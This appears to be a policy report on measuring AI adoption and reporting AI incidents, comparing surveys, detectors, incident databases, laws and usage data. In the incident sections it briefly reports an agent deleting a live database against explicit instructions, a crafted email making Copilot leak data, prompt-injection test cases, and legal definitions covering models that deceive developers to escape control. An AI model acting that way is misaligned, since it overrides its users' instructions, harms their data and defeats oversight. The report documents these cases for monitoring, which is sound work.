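Several international organisations already publish AI scores for countries. Tran (2026) had to use three sources, which differed in period and coverage, to compare the United States, China and France in *Who Can Change Course?*. One was the OECD's AI index, which covers 38 countries for 2024 but excludes China. Its five components are research and development, infrastructure, jobs and skills, policy environment, and international co-operation. Another was the International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness index, which includes China but describes 2023. The United States scores 0.77 on this index,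 France 0.70 and China 0.64.

The third source was a set of World Bank series, including research spending, broadband and patents. Tran used the years 2010 to 2023 as a common period, and the last US figure for researchers per million people was from 2022. Tran left missing values blank and kept the three sources separate rather than merging them into a new score. This was sensible because a merged score would have compared China in one year with France in another, and on fewer components.

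Tran retrieved these figures in October 2026, so the IMF's observation was almost three years old. GCOS accepts a delay of at most 30 days for air temperature. AI researchers need data sooner than climate scientists do, because the climate changed little between 2023 and 2026, while many of today's uses of AI did not exist in 2023.

The larger problem is what the indices measure, and newer data would not solve it. They cover drivers (research spending, infrastructure and skills) and responses (policy scores), but contain almost nothing about the pressures, states and impacts in between. France scores 0.71 for its policy environment, against a median of 0.44, but that score does not measure how many French employers screen applicants with AI or what happens to those applicants. Tran makes a similar point about public institutions, that a legal framework is no evidence of how an authority answered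 a well-founded complaint. The indices may still help a government judge whether it is ready for AI, which is roughly what the IMF designed its index for.

### How one phrase nearly doubled the American rate

The share of firms using AI, which official surveys measure, is the best documented of the ten candidate variables. The results depend heavily on the question asked.

In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", with examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group points out that one business may need AI to make what it sells while another may only have automated its customer service, and it isn't obvious that both "use AI" in the same sense. Under the original wording, a firm that used AI only for customer service or advertising could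 reasonably answer no.

In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured rate went from about 10% to 17%. Hardly any of that increase can be real growth, because the old series had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or about 0.15 points per fortnightly round, according to Allen's figures. The rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

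Allen reports that the change raised the rate by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, where many firms apparently used AI in the office rather than on the production line. Multiplying the whole of the old series by 1.7 would therefore give the wrong history for almost every industry. It would also distort comparisons between industries, because manufacturing had looked much further behind than it was.

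American workers were more likely than European workers to use AI, yet American firms appeared less likely to use it than European firms. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of this discrepancy to the old wording of the question. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that gives firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Only about 21% of the European firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing or sales.

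That ratio predicted American use poorly, which suggests that the difference is not well understood. In early 2025 about 7% of American firms used AI in production, and the St. Louis Fed projected from the European pattern that 34% would be using it for any purpose. When the Bureau changed its question, the rate reached only half of that. Starting from the 10% of October 2025, the projection would have been 45%, which is even further off. Europe's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. A list of eight technologies may remind respondents of uses that a general question does not, and the Bureau's more detailed questions found higher rates. It is also possible that American firms don't follow the European ratio.

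The two official figures may be similar today only by coincidence. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives the range, from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Ireland is close to the average, at 20.2%. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, shows that the definition is broad, since its examples of AI include chatbots, facial recognition and autonomous robots.

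Surveys of workers and executives give different results again. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports the newest, from the European Central Bank. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) put the figure at 30% of workers across the EU. The table lists these with the other recent figures.

| Who answered | When | What counted as use | Result | Reported by |
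|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | December 2025 to May 2026 | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 17–20% of firms | U.S. Census Bureau |
| EU firms with 10 or more employees | 2025 | Any of eight AI technologies | 20% of firms | Eurostat |
| Small and medium-sized EU firms | Published October 2026 | AI or "algorithmic management" | 42% of firms | The Brussels Times |
| Senior leaders of US firms | November 2025 | AI at the firm | 78% of the labour force works at such firms | Allen |
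| The same leaders | November 2025 | Large language models at the firm | 54% of the labour force works at such firms | Allen |
| US workers | November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% of the workforce | Allen |
| EU workers | Published October 2025 | AI tools at work | 30% of workers | European Commission |
| Employed people in the euro area | Published November 2026 | AI at least once a week | 44% of respondents | Business Quarter |

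Allen examines why American figures for AI use range from 18% to 78% within a few weeks of each other. Allen's main explanation is that they count different things. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms but employ 56%. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI, so a figure that weights each firm by its number of employees will be well above one that counts every firm equally.

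This explanation probably accounts for less of the gap than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports the Census survey rate both ways, and weighting by employment raises it from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 points of a 60-point gap, so the other 46 must have other causes. Allen mentions several possibilities, such as respondents who take the Census question to mean only substantial use, and executives who feel pressure to report that they are using AI. About a tenth of the Census respondents also answered that they did not know. Since the Bureau counts them in the total, leaving them out would raise the 18% to about 20%.

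Even within one survey, the result depends on whether the question is about the firm or its workers. In the Census data, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some workers evidently use AI without their employer formally adopting it. Countries could compare their results only if they measured the same kind of use.

### A specification for firms' use of AI

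A specification sheet would settle such choices in advance. The one below was also constructed for this report, but it takes the two-week window and most of the population definition from the American survey, and the list of technologies from the European one. Like GCOS's sheets, it gives a threshold and a goal for requirements that can be expressed as numbers.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
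| Definition | Share of firms in which anyone used at least one AI technology from a published list, for any business function, in the last two weeks |
| Population | Firms outside farming with at least one employee, with separate results for those with ten or more |
| Sampling frame | The national business register, divided by size and industry, with extra sampling of large firms |
| Frequency | Threshold: once a year. Goal: every three months |
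| Breakdowns | Size, industry, region and business function; every result both per firm and weighted by employment; "don't know" as a separate category |
| Delay | Threshold: six months after the answers arrive. Goal: four weeks |
| Uncertainty | Threshold: 3 percentage points either way for the national figure, with 95% confidence. Goal: 1 point. A follow-up of some firms that did not respond |
| Rule for changing the question | No change to the core question for five years. At any change, a random half of the sample gets the old wording and half the new for at least one full round, and the office publishes both results for every industry and size class |

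The definition says "anyone" because managers and workers otherwise give different answers, and "any business function" because of what happened in the United States. Under this definition, though, a firm where one employee asked a chatbot to shorten an email counts the same as a bank that runs its fraud detection on AI. The breakdown by function would help a little, since Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms with AI used it in no more than three functions. Eventually almost every firm will qualify and the variable will stop being useful, as happened with questions about whether a firm has a computer. A panel should therefore start piloting a measure of intensity now, such as hours of use, and expect it to replace this variable.

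The list of technologies needs to change sometimes, since nobody in 2021 would have listed AI agents. But adding an item can raise the rate, just as a new phrase can. An office could record the answer for each technology separately, so that anyone can recompute the total with last year's list.

The uncertainty figures determine how large the survey has to be. For a share near 20% in a simple random sample, a margin of 3 points requires about 680 responses, and a margin of 1 point requires about 6,100. Allen reports that the American survey gets around 20,000 responses every two weeks. Sixty countries could each reach a 3-point margin with about as many responses in total as the United States collects in a month. Breakdowns make a survey expensive, because a country that wants a 3-point margin for each of ten industries needs about 6,800 responses rather than 680.

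These margins cover only sampling error, and a low response rate can cause a much larger error. Bonney and colleagues put the response rate for the Census Bureau's AI questions at around 10%. Suppose that 18% of the firms that answered use AI but only 12% of those that didn't. The true rate would then be 12.6%, and the error of 5.4 points would be ten times the sampling margin for 20,000 responses. Statisticians can correct for size and industry, which they know from the register, but they can't correct in this way for firms that threw the questionnaire away because they don't use AI and thought it irrelevant. The sheet therefore includes a follow-up, in which an office telephones a few hundred of the firms that didn't answer and can at least find out whether they differ.

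Following the rule for changing the question takes few resources by comparison. If 10,000 firms had answered each wording in a single American round, their answers would have shown the effect of the new phrase to within about one percentage point. Small countries would need several rounds to learn as much about individual industries, or they could pool their results with their neighbours'.

### Checking declared use against public documents

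These survey figures depend on what respondents know and are willing to declare, so it would be valuable to check them against independent data, such as spending records. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the adoption rate at 46.6%, based on businesses' actual spending. But Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, and its customers are unlikely to resemble American business as a whole. Spending records also miss free chatbots and AI features bundled with other software.

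Another option is to look for traces of AI in the text an organisation publishes. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tried this with governments, whose own disclosures are incomplete. American agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found errors and omissions in the other agencies' inventories.

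Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from ten public sources, four American and six Chinese, with at most 100 from each source in any year. The American sources included the army journal *Military Review* and news from the military research agency DARPA. The Chinese sources included the internet regulator, the science ministry and the army's newspaper. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before ChatGPT. A commercial detector called Pangram divided each document into passages, classified each as human or AI-written, and gave the document a score from 0 (no AI text) to 1 (all AI text).

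In 2021 every source scored close to zero. By 2026 the average was 0.07 for the Chinese sources and 0.05 for the American ones, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing. The Chinese internet regulator had the highest reported score, 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.19). The Chinese science ministry scored 0.11 and *Military Review* 0.10. The White House science office and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, showed no sign of AI writing. The signal was strongest close to where officials make policy in the Chinese sample, and in essays and publicity in the American one.

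An average score of 0.13 could mean that AI wrote 13 of every 100 documents, or that it wrote about an eighth of each one. The score also doesn't estimate how many officials use AI, because using AI to analyse data or summarise a report leaves no trace in a press release. An office can therefore score low and still use AI heavily. This makes a high score better evidence against an office's claim that it doesn't use AI than a low score is for that claim, but even a high score only justifies a closer look.

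Some of the evidence is also limited. The White House office contributed five documents for 2026 and DARPA thirteen, and DARPA's interval runs from 0.00 to 0.20. Several sources contain only documents that mention AI, whose writers may be keener on AI than their colleagues. The difference between the two countries' averages is well within the margin of error and could reflect the types of document or the detector's accuracy in each language. Other researchers' tests rated Pangram the strongest commercial detector, but few independent tests have covered Chinese. Pangram partly funded the study.

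The 2021 baseline protects against mistaking officials' stiff prose for AI writing, because the detector would have wrongly flagged that prose in 2021 as well. But the baseline can't reveal AI text that the detector misses. If newer models or careful editing make such text more common, the score could fall while use rises. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running the analysis every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules registered in advance. They warn that publishing the results could encourage governments to disguise their AI writing.

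The same approach might work for companies. Atkinson and O'Bryan mention informal analyses that found signs of AI in the prepared remarks executives read to investors, but few in the filings American companies must submit to the securities regulator. A monitor could compare scores for these texts with the AI use that firms in the same industry report in surveys. If reported use jumped but the texts did not change, a new survey question or a new fashion among executives could plausibly explain the jump.

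Documents have a practical advantage over chatbot conversations because they are public. A monitor that switches to a new detector can run it on all the old texts and measure the difference, but only if someone has kept them. The Chinese science ministry's website retains material only from late 2023 onwards, so Atkinson and O'Bryan had to take its documents from the Internet Archive. By the time they checked their data, the ministry had removed one of its 2025 announcements and both files it linked to.

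## The case for starting with incident reports

An incident system requires less prior agreement than a list of variables. Nobody has to define a "use of AI", or choose between counting tokens and counting requests, to record that hiring software rejected a woman because of her age. Ministers, courts and regulators also have to act when somebody is hurt, whereas they can ignore a change in the share of firms using AI. A good report also describes how the harm happened, which engineers need to know to prevent it from happening again. No adoption survey contains that information.

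Medicine is one precedent. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, separately linked a rare pattern of limb defects in newborns to thalidomide, a drug the mothers had taken. They did not need worldwide figures on births and prescriptions, because the defects were so unusual that a few cases stood out. Governments later set up permanent schemes through which doctors report suspected side effects. An AI agent that deletes a company's database stands out as those defects did, but a job rejection by an AI system does not, because rejections are common.

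### From an event to a repair

Suppose a European vendor updates its recruitment software and the new version gives lower scores to applicants over 50. The EU AI Act's *definition* of a serious incident includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful age discrimination would qualify. The *trigger* for a report might be the vendor's monitoring flagging the falling scores, but a recruiter could well notice them first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

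Under the Act, the vendor must report the incident, in this case within 15 days. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date the vendor realised it had to report. Regulators could use the gaps between these dates to learn how long harm goes unnoticed. The vendor can give only a likely cause in an initial report and leave the root cause for the final one.

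The *investigation* might find that the new model treats an early graduation date as a sign of outdated skills. *Sharing* that finding matters because other vendors may have built products on the same model. *Corrective action* would mean withdrawing the update and rescoring the applicants it had marked down. Someone should then recheck the scores, because the first fix may not work.

### Why aviation keeps reports away from blame

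In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

Investigators could have learned most of what the crash later taught them from that near miss, in which nobody died. Near misses are also more common than disasters, and the people involved can explain what they were thinking. But pilots are reluctant to confess mistakes to an official who can suspend their licence. So since 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected their reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removed the names. The aviation regulator normally waives the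 penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Specialist investigators handle accidents, and under international rules their purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame.

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, though it's hard to say how much of that is due to reporting. After the TWA crash, for instance, the United States also required airliners to carry devices that warn of rising ground.

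AI regulators have not copied this arrangement. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. In the EU, the authorities that receive reports of serious incidents also enforce the AI Act, so a company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to the office that can fine it. That may be acceptable for deaths and other grave harm, which must be reported in aviation too. A confidential channel run by a body without enforcement powers would probably bring in far more reports of near misses.

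### What the public databases collect

Most of what researchers know about AI incidents comes from public databases. The three main general ones differ in their sources and rules:

| Database | Where the records come from | What qualifies | How editors or software classify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports, many submitted by the public | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Several optional schemes, none applied to every record |
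| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News articles, grouped by event | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to one | Type and severity of harm, people affected, place |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources and submissions, selected by hand | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation, including potential harm | Risk, harm, sector, system and governance |

All three depend heavily on what becomes public, so they miss events that no journalist covers. Gomez and colleagues add that harm outside English-speaking countries is systematically undercounted. Records rarely identify the model version involved, which makes it hard to tell whether failures at different companies have the same origin.

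A newer database concentrates on AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. Each record has a supporting quotation and distinguishes harm that occurred from harm only shown to be possible. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would independently agree.

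Harm had occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. It had occurred in 179 of the 202 reports of attacks and spontaneous failures, and in five of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations by security researchers. The 38% isn't a failure rate for agents, because it would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents were no safer.

The registry is more useful for finding what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, a kind InjecAgent doesn't cover. A developer whose agent passed all the tests would know nothing about how it behaves when it makes a mistake without being attacked. This is probably the best argument for incident reports, because it holds even if the registry has missed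 most incidents.

### Why the same event can be filed differently

Two of the registry's cases show how much the definition of an incident affects what gets counted. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a software platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Nobody documented any harm to a customer. The table below applies five definitions to these events and to the hiring example. The last two columns use legal definitions, including the one in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models.

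| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | Agent Incident Registry | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects a woman because of her age | Yes | Yes | No, if the software only ranks and isn't generative | Yes, if it breached equality law | No |
| Agent deletes a live database | Yes | Yes | Yes, as actual harm | Only if the damage was serious | No |
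| Researchers show that an assistant can leak data | Possibly, as a near harm | Hazard, not incident | Yes, as a demonstration | No | No |

Even incident databases that accept the same event can classify it differently. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish schemes that classify causes from those that classify harms. For the deleted database, the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme would record the system's purpose, its technology and the technical fault. MIT's causal scheme would record whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would record a tangible loss that has already occurred. MIT's other scheme would assign the event to one of seven risk domains and one of 24 subdomains.

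Reasonable editors using the same scheme may also disagree about whether an agent caused a loss or whether the person who gave it access to a live database did. Kumar and colleagues marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

Sidhu and colleagues consider it useful to have several taxonomies, because they answer different questions and one database can hold them all. They are more concerned about conflicting definitions, which determine who has to report. There is also no settled rule for whether a fault that recurs in a thousand offices counts as one incident or a thousand. An international system would have to agree on a rule before comparing countries, but it could start collecting reports earlier if it kept enough detail to recount the incidents later.

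The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* is the closest thing to a common specification. It has 29 criteria and lets countries adapt their responses to their own laws. According to A&O Shearman, the EU's draft guidance aims to align with it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Four legal duties in the EU and the United States deal specifically with AI incidents. The EU duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market.

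| Duty | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | Publication | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | No duty to publish reports | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk": serious incidents and remedies | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No duty to publish reports | August 2025 |
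| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | State authorities, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports by the new office | January 2027 |

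Article 73 has the widest reach because it covers high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit and education. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

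The Omnibus amended Article 113 to delay the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. The amendment does not name Article 73, which requires incident reporting, so that duty formally began in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so presumably nobody has to report until the delayed rules on which systems are high-risk take effect. Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when negotiators reached their provisional deal.

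The Act will also exempt most high-risk systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment product launched in 2026 could therefore stay outside the duty for years, although frequent model updates may bring many products under it.

The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the report generally goes to the AI Office if the same company develops both the model and the application, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office must pass the information on to a national authority. Sending these reports to one office may help with monitoring, because that office would see failures from several countries.

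The other three duties cover far fewer companies. The EU presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that such thresholds ignore the computing used to run a model. A developer can improve a smaller model's results by letting it work longer on each answer, so a capable product may fall below the threshold.

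California's definition is also narrow, and three of its four categories require harm. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition, though an earlier version of its bill referred to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

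South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents, a looser duty than reporting each one by a deadline. Laws that aren't about AI also cover some AI incidents. European banks, for example, must report major computer failures whatever the cause, under thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

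These laws should eventually produce much better records than newspapers do, but mostly officials will see them. Unless regulators share the records in some form, researchers in other countries will still rely on press reports.

### When a national incident should become international

Gomez and colleagues propose rules for when a country should involve others. They reviewed the EU and Californian rules and reporting systems in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, reduced 27 candidate criteria to eight, and arranged these in a flowchart. An official who follows it reaches one of three results: *escalate*, which mobilises an international response; *alert*, which offers information or support; or *discard*.

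1. Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, discard it. If the evidence is unclear, keep it and investigate.
2. Is the system in scope? The proposal excludes no field of use.
3. Has an AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has somebody stolen a dangerous model's weights, or has a developer lost the ability to stop its system? If so, escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
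4. Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, assess them together. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for similar deployments and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has any type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity? If so, escalate.
6. Is harm spreading across borders, or does containing it require other countries' help? Depending on the details, escalate or alert.
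7. Has the incident left irreversible harm with consequences abroad? If so, escalate.
8. Has a near miss revealed a weakness that other developers or countries may share? If so, alert.

One of their ten test cases concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot. Thousands of users, acting separately, used it to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Grok produced the images, so the case passes the first two questions, and none of the immediate triggers applies. The fourth question decides the outcome. Because all the images come from one feature of one system within a short time, an official would treat them as a single cluster and judge their combined severity. Gomez and colleagues' result was "escalate". An official who assessed each image separately might never have escalated the case, and SB 53 has no provision for adding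 up related incidents.

In another test case, researchers accessed an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues treated this as a near miss that called for an alert. Of the ten cases, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

Answering the seventh question requires a measure of permanence. Gomez and colleagues use a number, *D*, for the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1. They assess it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the system's technical state and repairing the effects on society. They apply this to Pravda, a Russian network that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Chatbots have repeated its claims as fact. A developer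 can block a website, but several companies would have to retrain their models to remove what the models have already learned. Since nobody knows *D* in the first days of an incident, officials would start from the highest value that fits the evidence.

The proposal's most useful feature is that some triggers don't require confirmed harm. A developer can see that somebody has stolen its model, but usually can't see what the thief does with it. The sixth question looks too broad. In the detailed version, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate, with no minimum severity. If this rule were applied literally, a chatbot that gave slightly wrong tax advice in France and Belgium would trigger an international response. The tests also rest on the researchers' judgements about ten incidents. For example, the researchers discarded the reported use of AI for military targeting as out of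 scope, even though their criteria exclude no field.

### Harms without an event

The main objection to starting with incident reports is that many of AI's effects are not distinct events with a date, and each case is small and ambiguous. Examples include hiring bias too thinly spread for any applicant to notice, a slow fall in translators' pay, and pupils learning less because a chatbot does their homework.

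Gomez and colleagues met this problem in their own tests. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, a figure that doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed, if any. Some hospitalisations and deaths became public, but the size of the larger group became known only because OpenAI had analysed its users' conversations.

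Supporters of incident reporting can reply that surveys could run alongside it, just as airports measure aircraft noise separately from pilots' reports. That is reasonable, but it partly weakens the case for starting with incident reports. To detect a slow change, a survey has to start before the change does and keep its definitions the same, so work on the variables can't wait until the incident system is running. The two could also help each other. If complaints about age came in from several countries, for example, statistical offices would have good reason to add a question about it.

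In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest another way to deal with harms that are always present. Experts would agree on an acceptable baseline for each harm and decide how large or fast a rise must be to count as a reportable event. For the ChatGPT figures, every large provider would have to report the same measurement every week, using a method that doesn't change. So far, companies have published only occasional snapshots.

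## The case for starting with AI companies' usage data

The main attraction of starting with usage data is that AI companies already hold it. The ChatGPT figures on psychosis and suicidal thoughts, for example, came from OpenAI's existing records. A statistical office has to write a questionnaire, send it out and wait for answers, whereas an AI company has a record of each request within seconds. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion, while the US Census Bureau's business survey, a large one, collects about 20,000 responses every two weeks.

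The records also cover things nobody would have put in a questionnaire. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes hourly data on the use of its chatbot, Claude. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the American tax deadline as on an average day in May. Data this detailed could show within days whether people take more medical questions to a chatbot when doctors go on strike.

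New uses also show up quickly in usage data. OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, and by August it could report that images and other media made up 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. By comparison, the Census Bureau kept its original question about AI for more than two years.

### How private conversations become statistics

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the company's method in detail. The tool, Anthropic Insights, starts with a random sample of conversations. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. If the answers are multiple choice, the software counts them.

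Open-ended answers have to be grouped, because Claude might summarise one conversation as "the user wants help rewriting a CV" and another as "the user is improving a job application". The system converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and puts summaries with similar numbers in the same group, or *cluster*. Claude then writes a name and description for each cluster, leaving out identifying details. The system drops or merges clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's staff check every description before outsiders see it, and no researcher sees the conversations themselves.

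Anthropic tested the protection by giving its clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify anyone. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic therefore plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. That would protect users better but hide more of the rare uses that people monitoring harm would most want to see.

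The statistics depend on how well Claude answers the questions. When Anthropic's researchers checked an early version by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. But they tested only descriptions of topics. Judging Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions is harder, and if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running and might decide that somebody who wants book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is a stationary activity. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead.

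### How a small error rate swamps a rare category

Fixed categories have their own problem. In an invented example, a company samples a million conversations a year and counts those in which a jobseeker wants to contest a rejection by screening software. The sample actually contains 200. The classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. In the second year, either the real number doubles, or it stays the same and the company switches to a new classifier that wrongly flags 0.15%.

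| | Year 1 | Year 2, real cases double | Year 2, new classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Real cases found | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| Other conversations flagged by mistake | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Published total | 1,180 | 1,360 | 1,680 |
| Apparent change | | +15% | +42% |

The published total for the first year is almost six times too high. This error makes a real doubling look like a modest rise and a change of software look like a crisis. The same classifier would distort the figure for a common category much less. If 400,000 of the conversations were about work, the published share would be about 36% instead of 40%.

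Someone could correct most of this by reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations and finding that only about 15% were genuine, but the privacy rules exist to prevent people from reading them. Anthropic's outside partners instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories with real Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

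Real categories can be even rarer than the invented one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules in about 0.002%. These shares correspond to at most 25 and five conversations, respectively. Even with a perfect classifier, a count of five is compatible with a true figure of about two to twelve. The data support the claim that such requests are rare, but a doubling before election day could easily go undetected.

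### The latest figures from three companies

Anthropic sampled a single week of conversations for earlier editions of its Economic Index, but for the June 2026 edition it sampled them every day through the spring. About 17% of conversations in its chat and office products produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. Anthropic also measured how much people delegate. When somebody produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in those products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming tool, had a single human prompt. A survey could hardly measure this, because few people count their prompts.

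Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their sessions. One in ten respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job in the next year. However, only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The results therefore describe regular Claude users, who are an unusual group.

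OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, uses a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The sample covers accounts that individuals manage and leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Automated tools sort messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, getting something done or expressing a view. OpenAI found that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to get something done at work as outside it. OpenAI's first country-by-country data, published in August, show that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most in a ranking of countries by messages per person.

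Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI by scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population aged 15 to 64, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains. The latest edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates were 18.8% of working-age people worldwide, 33.0% in the United States, 28.8% across the richer "Global North" and 16.2% across the "Global South", according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The estimates are least reliable where Microsoft has few users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that those for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain, and that some countries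 are given a regional average.

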